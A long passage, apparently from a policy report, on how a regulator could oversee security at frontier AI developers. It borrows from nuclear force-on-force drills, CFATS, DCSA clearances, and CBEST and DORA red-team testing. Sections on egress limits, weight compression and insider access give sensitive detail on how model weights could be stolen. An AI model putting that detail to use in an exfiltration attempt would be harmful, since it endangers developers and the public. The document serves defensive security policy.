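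In 2025 the NRC carried out 162 security inspections at power plants and the two fuel factories, and recorded 64 findings. It grades most findings at power plants by colour, from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red (high significance), and 57 of the 64 were green. It graded the other seven on a separate scale, from IV (least serious) to I (most serious), which it uses for certain other violations and for all violations at the fuel factories. Five of these were at level IV and two were more serious.

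Findings fell by 48 percent from 2024. Inspections fell by only 10 percent, so inspectors made far fewer findings per visit. The NRC attributes this largely to fewer problems with cybersecurity, access control and equipment, but also to its shift towards inspections that focus on risk and performance. A drop in findings can therefore reflect better security, less thorough inspections, or both. An AI regulator that changed its inspection methods every year would have the same difficulty interpreting its findings.

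After a green finding, the owner only has to correct the fault. More serious findings can lead to extra inspections and eventually a shutdown order. The NRC can also fine an owner or suspend its licence. It does not publish the details of serious findings, because an attacker could use them to find a plant's weaknesses.

### A mock attack on the guards

The NRC stages mock armed assaults on nuclear plants because documents and equipment checks can't show how guards would react to a real one. In these force-on-force exercises, a mock attack force with the abilities in the design basis threat tries to get past the plant's guards and disable a complete target set. The guards carry out their real defence plan to stop it, and both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition. The NRC designs the scenarios to probe weak points in the plant's strategy.

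The NRC has led these exercises at power plants since 1991, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required one at every plant every three years, according to Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*.

In 2025 the NRC held 18 of these inspections with 33 exercises. It judged 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective, and cancelled three others. When an exercise is ineffective, the NRC treats the result as a performance deficiency and uses a written procedure to decide how serious it is. The public does not learn which sites failed or how.

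A success rate of 91 percent is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that real attacks would fail as often, because plants know in advance that an exercise is coming and the mock attackers have only the abilities that the NRC gave them. The two failures are arguably more useful, because they show that a site with approved plans, trained guards and years of routine inspections can still lose to the attacker it prepared for.

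The NRC is now giving up control of the exercises. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) proposed giving plant owners a larger role in writing the scenarios, and the commissioners agreed in April 2026. They went further and decided that, after the current three-year cycle, the owner will conduct the exercise and the NRC will only observe. Staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for this change, under which the NRC will stop using its own mock attackers and laser equipment. The commissioners also merged eight of the agency's eleven security inspection procedures into two new ones.

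The NRC defends the changes in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, arguing that it can pursue the same goals with about half the resources. It would look at a plant's overall security activities and spend less time on lists of separate requirements. In June 2026 the agency also proposed to rewrite the security rules themselves. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) invites comments on the draft, which the NRC says would replace decades-old prescriptive requirements with a performance-based framework. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would let owners greatly weaken their protection to save money.

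There is no evidence yet on who is right. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but once owners conduct the exercises, the best evidence of a decline will come from companies testing themselves. More flexible rules make this problem worse, because a regulator that no longer prescribes the measures relies more on a realistic test of the outcome.

### Contractors with classified work

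The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) assesses companies as well as buildings. It runs most of the National Industrial Security Program, under which contractors protect classified information. To access this information, a company needs a facility clearance, an official decision that it is fit to have access at a given level. A company cannot apply on its own, but must be sponsored by a government agency or an already cleared contractor because a contract requires the access.

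DCSA then looks at who controls the company. The company must disclose foreign shareholders and directors, and certain foreign debts, contracts and income. Foreign ownership does not automatically rule a company out, but DCSA can demand limits that depend on how much influence the foreign owner has. If the owner has a small stake and no right to a seat on the board, a formal resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. If the owner controls the company, DCSA may require it to transfer its voting rights to cleared American citizens.

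The company's key managers and everyone who handles classified material need personal clearances. DCSA investigates them, then enrols them in continuous vetting, which checks criminal, financial and terrorism records for new warning signs. The company must also run an insider-threat programme. It appoints a senior official, trains staff to recognise warning signs, and combines information from different departments. For example, a manager might know that an engineer is angry about a missed promotion, while the IT department has noticed the same engineer copying files at night.

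DCSA staff periodically review how the company protects classified material, and a company that fails badly can lose its clearance. Losing clearance is a severe penalty for a firm that depends on defence contracts, but Mitch and colleagues point out that it matters less to a firm that can do without classified work. Frontier developers sell mostly to businesses and consumers, so several could probably give up a clearance if the conditions became too burdensome.

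The programme also covers less than an AI regulator would need to cover. A clearance applies to information the government has classified, which normally doesn't include a developer's commercial weights. A company could therefore protect its government work perfectly while keeping its best model on a poorly secured commercial cluster. A similar gap already exists in ordinary government use. Federal agencies can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services, and Mitch and colleagues note that the developers can offer this access without applying the full set of controls where they build the models.

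Even so, the ownership checks would fill a gap, since AI developers have no detailed standard for vetting investors. DCSA has an established method for assessing who could put pressure on a company, and a regulator could apply it to a developer's investors. The regulator would also have to check the developer's compute suppliers, because a foreign owner of a data centre may be able to access the machines without owning shares in the developer.

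### Choosing the attacker for an AI developer

The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues sketch borrows heavily from these programmes. A new federal institute would sort developers by training compute, much as CFATS sorted facilities by chemical quantities. A developer that used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model would have to assess its vulnerabilities, write a security plan and get it approved, aiming for protection at about SL3 to SL4. One outcome-based standard could require developers to keep sophisticated states from stealing or tampering with the weights.

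The comparison with chemicals works only in part. A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous today as it was in 2007, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute threshold would over time miss models that deserve protection. It could also miss a small model that a developer has trained on the outputs of its best one. A regulator could use compute to decide which developers to examine first, then set the required protection based on what their models can do.

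RAND's attacker classes could provide the design basis threat. RAND describes an OC4 operation as roughly a hundred specialists working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million and the support of a state. That is a useful start, but a company would need more detail to design its defences. The regulator would have to specify whether the attacker has help from an employee, whether it can compromise a supplier, and how many unknown software flaws it can use. An attacker that fails for a year to break in over the internet might succeed in a day with a system administrator's help.

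Defending against a threat of this kind would require more of AI developers than the NRC requires of reactor owners. NRC rules have long excused owners from protecting their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The government takes responsibility for those attacks. The attacker at OC4 is a state by definition, so an AI company would have to withstand attacks that a nuclear operator may leave to the armed forces.

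The difference is reasonable because a military attack on a reactor would be an act of war, which states seldom risk, whereas states routinely steal data from companies and rarely suffer much for it. The government also cannot defend a company's network from outside the way an air force can defend a power station. But if officials require a company to withstand a foreign intelligence service, they should probably share with it some of what they know about that service's methods.

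Timing would also be a problem. Outside estimates put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so both would be in breach of an immediate OC4 requirement. The regulator would have to stop their work or overlook the breach, and companies would soon learn to expect breaches to be overlooked. The regulator could avoid this by requiring protection only against OC3 at first and approving a dated plan for reaching OC4, but the weights would remain exposed to states in the meantime.

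### Plans for sites that keep changing

Mitch and colleagues expect that oversight can be more tailored than in other industries because there are few frontier developers. CFATS inspectors were supposed to cover about 1,600 sites a year. If a regulator spent 3,000 hours a year on each of ten developers, similar to what the NRC spends on a reactor, it would need the equivalent of about 18 full-time inspectors.

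A reactor changes little from year to year, but an AI developer may add a data centre, move to a different cloud provider or rewrite its training software within a few months. A security plan approved in January could be out of date by June, and the three-year interval between cyber inspections at nuclear sites would be far too long for AI developers.

NRC rules offer a partial solution. They have long let a nuclear plant owner change its security plan without prior approval, as long as the change does not make the plan less effective and the owner reports it. An AI regulator could do the same for routine changes and require advance approval for a few important ones, such as copying weights to a new provider or giving another group of employees access. The regulator would still need people who can tell which changes are important, because even a small change to the software that schedules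 training jobs might let every researcher run a program that reads the weights.

Defining the site is also difficult. A chemical plant has a boundary and usually one operator, whereas a developer's model weights may be stored in several data centres owned by other firms. A plan that covered only the developer's offices would miss most of the machines, so the regulator would also have to approve the arrangements at each provider or hold the developer responsible for them.

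The largest difference from nuclear security is that a thief can copy model weights without leaving anything missing. Nuclear factories weigh and count their material, and a shortage is a sign that something has gone wrong. An AI regulator can't detect theft this way, so it has to rely more on controlling and recording what leaves the system.

Shutting down a nuclear reactor makes it much less dangerous, although the fuel still needs protection. Mitch and colleagues would let their regulator halt an AI model's training or deployment until the developer fixes a serious fault, but somebody could still steal the model's weights during the halt. To reduce that risk, the order would have to require the developer to move the weights to isolated storage or delete surplus copies.

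The idea of a target set applies well to AI developers. A developer could list the smallest combinations of things an attacker would need to obtain usable weights. One might be an encrypted copy of the weights and its key. Another might be a single administrator's account, if it can open the storage and switch off the alarms. An assessor who found several combinations with only one item would know where the plan is weakest without first checking hundreds of controls. Only an engineer who knows the system could judge whether the list is complete.

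Existing inspection methods suit training compute better than model weights. A data centre has a fence, doors, power lines and guards, so officials who have assessed chemical or nuclear sites could judge much of its physical protection with little extra training. They could also run a mock break-in, which might take one night. Testing the network requires a red team (a group authorised to attack the developer's systems), whose work may last months.

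### Vetting the people with access

All three American programmes check people as well as equipment. For AI developers, checking people is probably the most contested part of the method. Some developers have reportedly begun to vet staff themselves, according to Mitch and colleagues, although few details are public. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help.

| Option | What officials would do | Who could take part | Main difficulty |
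|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Full DCSA investigation, then continuous vetting | US citizens only | Excludes foreign researchers and adds to DCSA's workload |
| Tailored investigation | Selected checks, such as links to foreign intelligence; the developer decides what to do with the result | Possibly foreign nationals too | DCSA would need new legal authority and procedures |
| Database screening | Compare names with security databases and return a pass or fail | Anyone whose details the developer submits | Finds only people already on record |

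The best argument for government vetting is that a developer can check references and criminal records but has no access to watchlists or counterintelligence files. Chemical companies had the same limitation. Under CFATS, CISA checked their employees and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. GAO found that CISA officials and all the industry representatives it interviewed considered the loss of this service the most significant security challenge since the law expired.

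The results of the chemical programme support both sides. DHS says it vetted about 500,000 people and identified 13 on the watchlist, or one in 38,000. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the programme, roughly a dollar for each person it was vetting when the law expired. Over eight years that comes to about $300,000 per match, which is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack. But a match does not prove that the person was planning one, and the figures cannot show how many dangerous people the list missed or how many never applied because they expected a check.

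A terrorist watchlist would also be the wrong tool for a frontier developer, because foreign intelligence services are a greater threat to it. Those services can choose recruits with clean records or pressure an employee who passed every check when hired. Continuous vetting might detect sudden debts or an arrest, but not a threat against an employee's parents abroad. Mitch and colleagues add that vetting aimed at espionage and terrorism may miss insiders who are careless or want money.

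False alarms would be common because real spies are rare. Suppose a developer submits 3,000 names, three of them belonging to foreign agents. If the check catches two of the three and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else, about 32 people fail, 30 of them innocent. The developer sees only a pass or fail for each person, so it cannot tell which two are agents. It would probably move all 32 away from sensitive work, and the innocent ones would have no way to contest the result unless the government created an appeal procedure.

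The most serious objection to clearance requirements is their effect on recruitment. AI research depends heavily on foreign-born researchers, and Mitch and colleagues warn that the requirements could shut many of them out and slow development. Citizenship is also a crude measure of loyalty, since a citizen can take a bribe as easily as anyone else. Employment law also limits screening. California, for example, bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application.

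DCSA might not be able to take on the work quickly. Mitch and colleagues called its backlog of investigations substantial, although the May 2025 Federal News Network article they cite reported that it had fallen by 24 percent. Privacy is an obstacle even for a small, voluntary programme. In September 2026, GAO recommended that CISA find voluntary ways for chemical companies to resume vetting staff. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns, although CISA officials had told GAO that the lack of vetting was a significant risk.

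Unlike the simpler checks, clearances allow officials to share classified warnings with a developer's cleared staff. The developer might need to have only a few security staff cleared for this, rather than its researchers, although the cleared staff could not pass on everything they learned.

The case for vetting is much stronger for people who can access the model's weights than for a company's whole workforce. A developer that wants to keep foreign researchers could let them work on the model through systems that never expose the weights, and reserve the strictest vetting for the few administrators who can access them. But if researchers can still reach the weights indirectly, vetting the administrators leaves most of the risk in place, and the developer would do better to close that route before vetting anyone.

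## Testing defences by simulated attack

A developer with an approved security plan and vetted staff can still lose its model weights if its defences fail under attack. An official red-team exercise tests those defences directly, without most of the staff knowing about it. It shows how defenders behave on an ordinary day more realistically than a mock attack at a nuclear plant, which the guards know about in advance.

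### How an official exercise runs

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime, so an exercise begins with legal agreements. Under CBEST, a scheme run by British financial supervisors, private testers attack banks and other important financial firms. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the firm to confirm that it has the right contracts before an exercise can move past the hiring stage. The firm must also agree to give the supervisor, on request, every draft and final document the testers produce. An AI developer that rents its machines would also need its cloud provider's permission.

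A few senior people at the firm, called the control group, manage the exercise and keep it secret from their colleagues. They and the supervisor agree on which systems the testers will attack and what the testers should try to do. At an AI developer, the goal might be to copy a file from the store that holds the model weights. A dummy file of the same size and with the same protection would be safer to use than the real weights, because taking the real ones would create another copy that a thief could steal.

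A separate company then gathers threat intelligence, meaning evidence about who might attack the firm and how. It also looks for information about the firm that an outsider could find, and turns its findings into scenarios. Under CBEST it must consider a malicious insider and an attack through a supplier. The testers base their plan on these scenarios so they imitate probable attackers instead of using the methods they prefer.

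CBEST normally requires testers to work on the firm's live systems, where a mistake could cause a crash or expose data. The control group can therefore halt the exercise at any time, and it may let the testers get far enough to do damage but make them stop there. The same rule would suit a test of whether somebody could tamper with a training run, with the testers showing that they could change the run but leaving it unaltered.

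During the attack, the testers usually report to the control group and the supervisor every week. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, so they have time to test the deeper defences.

Afterwards the testers report how far they got in each scenario and what they think they could have achieved with more time. They also assess how well the firm detected and responded to them. The firm writes a repair plan, and the supervisor follows its progress for six to twelve months or longer. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), a summary of that year's tests, advises firms to check that their repairs work in practice. The simplest check is to let testers try the same route again.

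### Five months inside a federal agency

In 2023, a CISA red team carried out a simulated attack on a large, unnamed civilian agency of the US government. CISA (2024) published an unusually detailed account of the exercise on 11 July 2024. The exercise lasted about eight months, and the team spent the last three working openly with the agency's staff. CISA did not need the agency's consent, because the law lets it look for weaknesses in federal information systems with or without notice. That power does not cover an AI developer's own network.

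The team began by imitating a sophisticated state attacker. It got into one part of the network through a known software flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months, and into another by tricking an employee with an email. It eventually gained full control of the agency's main network, including its most sensitive servers, and from there reached systems at other federal organisations. Once it had achieved its main goals, it also imitated less skilled attackers to see whether the defenders would notice them. According to CISA, the defenders did not detect the team in the first five months.

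A control audit could have found some of the faults, such as passwords for powerful accounts that nobody had changed in more than eight years. An auditor would probably have missed others, since the agency did have detection software and people to investigate incidents. The software had blocked several of the team's tools, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour without the security team knowing.

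A bug in one of the red team's tools accidentally sent 8 gigabytes of data across the network in one afternoon, and the agency's systems did not flag it as unusual. At 8 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy a terabyte of model weights in 125 days, less than the five months the team spent inside. A developer with a strict limit on outbound data should do much better, but a red team could check whether anyone responds when the limit is reached.

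The agency's defenders had been good at catching their internal red team, whose methods they knew. CISA's team used different methods and got past nearly all of their detection. A developer that always uses the same people to test its defences could easily have the same problem.

CISA also notes that ordinary audits rarely test routes between organisations, because of divided ownership and legal agreements. For an AI developer, these routes would be its connections to cloud providers and data contractors, which a test limited to the developer's own network would miss.

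This was one agency, and organisations have more reason to publish an instructive failure than an uneventful test, so the case is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. CISA has also tested organisations that asked for it. Its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes one such test, of an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector. A developer could make a similar request without any new law.

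### Working openly with the defenders

In the last three months of the federal exercise, the attackers and defenders worked together. Security specialists call this purple teaming because it combines a red team of attackers with a blue team of defenders. CISA's team met the agency's technical staff every week but did not tell them which machines it had entered, so the staff had to learn to find the traces themselves. They became faster at responding to known methods and discovered activity they had previously missed.

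The agency also made substantial repairs. It removed more than 30 percent of its Windows service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people), rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch, and introduced new ways to detect servers that send unusual data out of the network. Adding this kind of detection is also one of the most useful things an AI developer could do.

Purple teaming is less threatening than a secret attack, so a developer might accept it first. It is good for finding and fixing faults quickly, but it can't show whether staff would notice an attack they hadn't been told about. If the same team later attacks in secret, defenders who have spent three months learning its methods will probably catch it, and the regulator will learn little about how they would handle other attackers.

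### Tests that financial supervisors require

CISA used its own red team, whereas financial supervisors in Britain and the EU make firms hire testers, and the supervisors oversee the work. The British scheme, CBEST, has existed since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, supervisors can request a test during regular oversight or after an incident, and firms can also ask for one.

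The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires similar tests of important financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details. It covers the largest banks and stock exchanges, for example, unless the authority decides that a test is not justified. Firms must be tested at least once every three years, according to the unofficial guide *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*.

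| | CISA's 2023 exercise | CBEST | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | CISA's own red team | Private testers accredited by the Bank of England | Private testers or the firm's own, with outside testers at least every third time |
| Length of the attack | About five months | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Role of officials | Plan and carry out the attack | Agree the scope and review the results | Approve the scope, intelligence report and attack plan |
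| What follows | Three months of cooperation | A repair plan that the supervisor tracks | A joint replay of the attack, a repair plan and an attestation |

Overseeing tests takes far fewer officials than carrying them out. The EU rules require a test manager and at least one alternate for each test. These officials need enough expertise to question the testers' proposals, but they do not have to carry out the attacks themselves. An AI regulator could also start with a small staff if it could find testers who understand training clusters.

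Under the EU rules, an outside testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more people with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can hire testers who don't meet these requirements if it manages the added risk. An AI regulator would probably have to use that exception often at first, because few people have both attacked networks professionally and worked with large AI models.

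The firm chooses and pays the testers, so they have a reason not to upset it. To limit this, CBEST requires testers to tell the supervisor if the firm leaves weak systems out of the scope, warns its defenders or presses for a favourable report. The Bank of England also strongly encourages firms to change testers between exercises. An AI regulator could go further and choose the testers itself, especially as there would be only a few tests each year.

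The supervisor receives CBEST reports without technical details such as server names. This protects the firm if somebody steals the supervisor's copy, but the supervisor has to rely on others to confirm whether a particular repair worked. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by reading the full report on the developer's premises.

Neither scheme certifies that a firm is secure. The Bank says that CBEST is not a pass/fail test, and an EU attestation confirms that the firm carried out the test properly. In 2025, the testers in 13 CBEST exercises recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per exercise. That count excludes failed attempts, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The testers exploited basic faults, including weak passwords, unpatched systems and poor separation between parts of the network. These firms belong to one of the most closely supervised industries in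 the country, so AI developers that have never faced an independent test probably have some of the same faults.

An EU rule allows several firms that depend on the same technology supplier to take part in a joint exercise that includes the supplier's systems. This rule would be especially useful for AI. If three developers rented machines from one cloud provider, a regulator could have the provider tested once instead of three times, and then test each developer's own arrangements separately.

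### What a government team adds, and why a developer might refuse

A government team can use classified intelligence about how foreign services have broken into other organisations, whereas a private team has to work mostly from public reports and its own experience. Government teams may also have more experience of isolated networks, because governments keep their own secrets on them. Much of the protection at SL5 comes from isolation, and a tester who has only tested banks may not know where isolation tends to fail.

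Officials can also spend longer on an attack. CISA's lasted nearly twice as long as the EU minimum, and no client was paying for it by the week. The extra time helps against a well-run developer, because attackers may have to wait for somebody to make a mistake.

Mitch and colleagues include independent government penetration tests in the strictest regime they propose, and recommend wider access to government testing even if the industry remains self-regulated. The National Security Agency (NSA) founded an AI Security Center in 2023, which already offers such tests to industry partners. The center's main task is to advance AI security in the defence industry, so a developer with few defence contracts might not qualify.

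A developer could have good reasons to refuse such a test. It might interrupt a training run worth tens of millions of dollars, and the report would be a guide to the developer's weak points. If the agency running the test also enforced the rules, it could penalise the developer for problems it found. Customers abroad might dislike an American intelligence agency having been inside the company's network. The developer might also fear that the agency would keep a newly discovered flaw for its own use.

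Some of these problems are fairly easy to fix. The EU rules encourage authorities not to let a test manager supervise the same firm during the test, and an AI regulator could separate testing from enforcement completely. Using a dummy file would keep the testers from obtaining the real weights. Secrecy is harder to deal with. If a team broke in using a classified method, it might be unable to explain the method to the developer's uncleared engineers, who then could not fix the fault.

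### What a passed test proves

A few failed attempts by a red team to reach the weights give a regulator little evidence about how likely a real attacker is to succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n.

If all n attempts fail, statisticians can calculate an upper bound on p, the true success rate. The bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true success rate were above this bound, the defence would have had less than a 5 percent chance of stopping every attempt.

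| Attempts, all failed | 95 percent upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 59 | Just under 5 percent |

The EU rules require at least three scenarios in each test. If each attack had a 60 percent chance of success, all three would still have a 6 percent chance of failing. A firm that ran three scenarios every three years would need 20 tests to reach 59 attempts, and the last test would be 57 years after the first.

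The bound uses only the test results. A regulator that has also audited the developer's controls and read its security plan may have good reason to believe the true rate is far lower. But then most of its confidence comes from the audit and the plan, so it should not claim that the test established the lower rate.

### Why real exercises prove even less

Attempts in real exercises are rarely independent. The same people often run every scenario with similar tools, so they may miss the same weakness each time. In the worst case, three scenarios fail for the same reason and count as only one attempt, which puts the bound back at 95 percent. Changing testers helps because a new team is less likely to miss the same weaknesses.

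This problem is extreme in automated tests. A program could try and fail 59 times in one night to move a dummy file past an egress limit, but if it used the same method every time, the last 58 failures would add almost no information to the first. Varying the method would make the result more informative about the egress limit, but would not test whether an attacker could bribe somebody to raise it.

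The system being tested also changes. If a developer replaces its storage software after two tests, the results of those tests are weak evidence about the new system. A regulator that counts only recent tests will therefore always have only a few results.

The testers are also usually weaker than the attacker the developer fears. EU rules require a team of at least three people and a test of at least 12 weeks, which comes to 36 person-weeks of work. RAND's OC4 attacker has about a hundred specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, more than 140 times as much. Many test teams are larger than the minimum, but none is likely to come close to 5,200 person-weeks.

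Testers also have to obey the law. They cannot threaten an engineer's family or spend two years getting an agent hired. CBEST exercises may leave out physical attacks. Government testers also have reason not to use a secret software flaw, because the test might reveal it to the developer, who would want to fix it.

The control group can make up for some of this by giving the testers a leg-up, such as an ordinary employee's account. The testers then do not have to spend weeks obtaining one, and the test shows what would happen if a real attacker bribed that employee. If the testers still fail, that is much better evidence that the defences work than a failure from outside. It is still evidence about only one kind of insider, since an administrator could do far more.

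### What a failed defence proves

One successful attack proves that there was at least one way in. If three testers can take the dummy file in 12 weeks, a state with a hundred specialists almost certainly could too. The regulator can therefore conclude, without statistics, that the developer has failed even the security levels meant to stop attackers far more capable than the testers.

The regulator has to take into account any help the testers received. If the control group gave them an administrator's account, their success would not show that an outsider could have obtained one. Once the developer has repaired the fault, a retest can show that that route is closed, but not that there are no others.

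Besides whether the testers succeeded, the regulator can record how long they went unnoticed, which layers stopped them, and how quickly the defenders removed them. If the testers spend 10 weeks undetected inside the network but fail to reach the weights, the developer has technically passed. The regulator should still treat the result as a serious warning, because a real attacker would not have to leave after 12 weeks.

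### What a regulator could certify

This method works best at SL3, because a good private team can roughly match the skills and resources of the attackers expected at that level. A regulator could certify that a team of a stated size, working on stated dates, failed to take a dummy file from the systems in scope, even with an employee's account, and that the defenders noticed the attack within a stated time. Together with an audit of RAND's 262 controls, that would be good evidence that a developer meets SL3. The certificate should expire after about a year, or sooner if the developer makes a major change to how it stores the weights.

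At SL4, only a government team with classified intelligence and many months to work would come close to matching the expected attacker's abilities. It would be valuable to know that the defences had withstood such a team, but the regulator would still need to know which methods the team had held back.

No simulated attack can show that a system meets SL5, because no test team will have the resources of the most capable states or their freedom to break the law. A regulator would have to judge mainly by how the system is built, for example whether it has any connection through which the weights could leave. It should still order a test, because even a much weaker team may get in.

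## Protections specific to model weights and training compute

Existing inspectors will often be unfamiliar with judging how a developer has built its systems. A power grid inspector knows what a sound firewall looks like, but has probably never assessed whether an AI chip keeps its memory private or whether someone interfered with a training run.

### Weights in use

A developer can encrypt its model weights on disk and on the network, but chips have to decrypt them to calculate with them. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) takes up a terabyte at one byte each. If each chip has room for 100 gigabytes, one running copy fills ten chips, and a public service that runs 500 copies has unencrypted weights on 5,000 chips.

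An ordinary computer, called the host, sends work to each group of chips. Unless the hardware prevents it, whoever controls the host may be able to read the weights from the chips' memory. The assessor should ask for a diagram showing every place where the weights exist in readable form, every program that can access them there, and everyone who can change those programs. Only an engineer who has run a large cluster is likely to spot what the diagram leaves out, such as a debugging tool that saves the contents of memory after a crash.

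RAND pointed out in 2024 that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to all of its weights. A program that answers customers' questions, for example, only needs to send text to the model and get text back. An assessor can therefore ask the developer to justify fuller access for each program that has it. Some programs will need it, such as the tools researchers use to study how a model works internally.

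### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing isolates data in use, and a strong version for AI chips works roughly like this:

1. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its firmware (its built-in software) and settings.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer put into the hardware. This signed report is called an attestation.
3. A separate server that holds the decryption key for the weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list.
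4. If they match, the server sends the key in a form that only this chip can use.
5. The chip shuts the host out of its memory, decrypts the weights and does its work. It encrypts the results before it lets the host back in.

An assessor can test this by sending each chip a random number and asking for a new attestation that includes it, so the developer can't reuse an old report. A program can do this for every machine on the developer's list, but it will miss any unlisted machines. The assessor should also ask the developer to load unapproved firmware onto a spare chip and show that the server withholds the key.

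An attestation shows which software a chip is running, but not whether that software is safe. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also warns that an intruder might combine several permitted operations to get data out, and that current products have no mechanism to stop this. It suggests that the firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or that the developer could allow only larger blocks of operations that its engineers have verified in advance. To judge either remedy, an assessor would need to understand cryptography, chip firmware and AI software. Few people know all three, so a regulator would probably need a small team.

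Commercial chips already offer part of this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and commercial suppliers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) notes that some servers that run models lack these features. When a developer says it uses confidential computing, the assessor should ask which chips have it, whether it stays on during training, and which attacks the supplier doesn't claim to protect against.

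### Hardware modules for weights

A hardware security module is a device that stores a cryptographic key and uses it on request, but has no command for exporting it. A similar module for model weights would take in a prompt and return the model's response, with no command for exporting the weights.

RAND's 2024 study recommended developing such devices. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites this recommendation in arguing that some parts of SL5 do not exist yet. Weights are much harder to protect this way than keys. A key is a few hundred or a few thousand bits long and fits in one small device. The weights of a large model fill many chips that constantly exchange data, so the whole group of chips would have to work as a single module.

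An assessor would ask for a weight module's design, the full list of commands it accepts, and the results of an independent laboratory's attempts to extract data from it. The SL5 standard requires network encryption devices to have a certificate under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, so an inspector could check the certificate without repeating the tests. Weight modules would need a similar scheme, with laboratories that understand AI chips.

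### Egress limits

An egress limit works even against unforeseen attacks. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't steal more than that, whatever the method.

The assessor estimates how long a theft would take by dividing the size of the weights by the speed of the connection. A trillion parameters at one byte each is 8 × 10^12 bits. Transferring them would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

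A thief could shorten these times by compressing the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work which found that compression to about one bit per parameter is likely feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards.

| Outbound limit | Time at 8 bits per parameter | Time at 1 bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
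| 32 megabits a second | 2.9 days | 8.7 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 12 days |

A developer can't set an egress limit arbitrarily low, because the model's answers have to get out too. If a token takes about four bytes, a public service that produces a million tokens a second needs 32 megabits a second. The limit therefore protects an internal research cluster much better than a busy public service.

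Developers can lower the limit by sending less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text generally compresses better than weights do. It also suggests having a weaker model write the full replies and ask the most capable model only short questions. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area.

The 93-day estimate also depends on the limit covering every route out. If a cluster has ten outbound links and each has its own limit of 1 megabit a second, a thief who uses all ten needs only about nine days. The developer may have forgotten to limit a backup link or the separate network that administrators use for repairs. An employee could also carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends restricting and monitoring all outbound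 channels, and letting a server send messages only in reply to incoming requests.

To check the routes, the assessor must compare the network drawings with the actual cables in the building and measure the top speed of each link with a test device. A good network engineer could do this with little knowledge of AI, so this is one of the easiest of these protections for existing inspectors to assess.

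The assessor also has to find out who can raise the limit. *SNAS* (2026) describes how Snowflake, a cloud data company, controls outbound speed with a program that schedules when each packet of data leaves, using a limit the company can set for each machine. Software limits like this are practical, but an intruder with the right administrator's account might be able to change them. The SL5 standard therefore requires hardware to enforce the limit on systems that hold the most sensitive weights. The assessor would still need to know who can replace that hardware and whether a second person has to approve the replacement.

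Limiting the rate of outgoing data only gives staff more time to notice a theft. An assessor could test whether they would notice by arranging a slow transfer of dummy data, without telling most of them, and measuring how long they take to stop it. With a limit of 1 megabit a second, a response within two days leaves a comfortable margin, but a thief could already have a compressed copy of the weights if the staff take three weeks.

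### Software and chip supply chains

A developer can protect its own network well and still install a program or chip that somebody else has tampered with. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code. No assessor could read that much, but the developer can limit which code runs on machines that handle the weights. The SL5 standard requires that these machines run only programs the developer has tested and signed, and that nobody write and run code on them interactively.

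The assessor would ask for a list of the approved programs, the outside software in each one, and a record of who tested and signed each one. A software security engineer could then rebuild a few programs from their source code and check that they match the versions in use. A mismatch could have an innocent cause, but the developer should be able to explain it.

Replacing outside software with in-house programs isn't always safer. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that many people have used popular public tools and found their flaws, while a new internal tool may contain flaws nobody has found yet. An assessor should therefore see how a developer tested its own tools before giving it credit for writing them.

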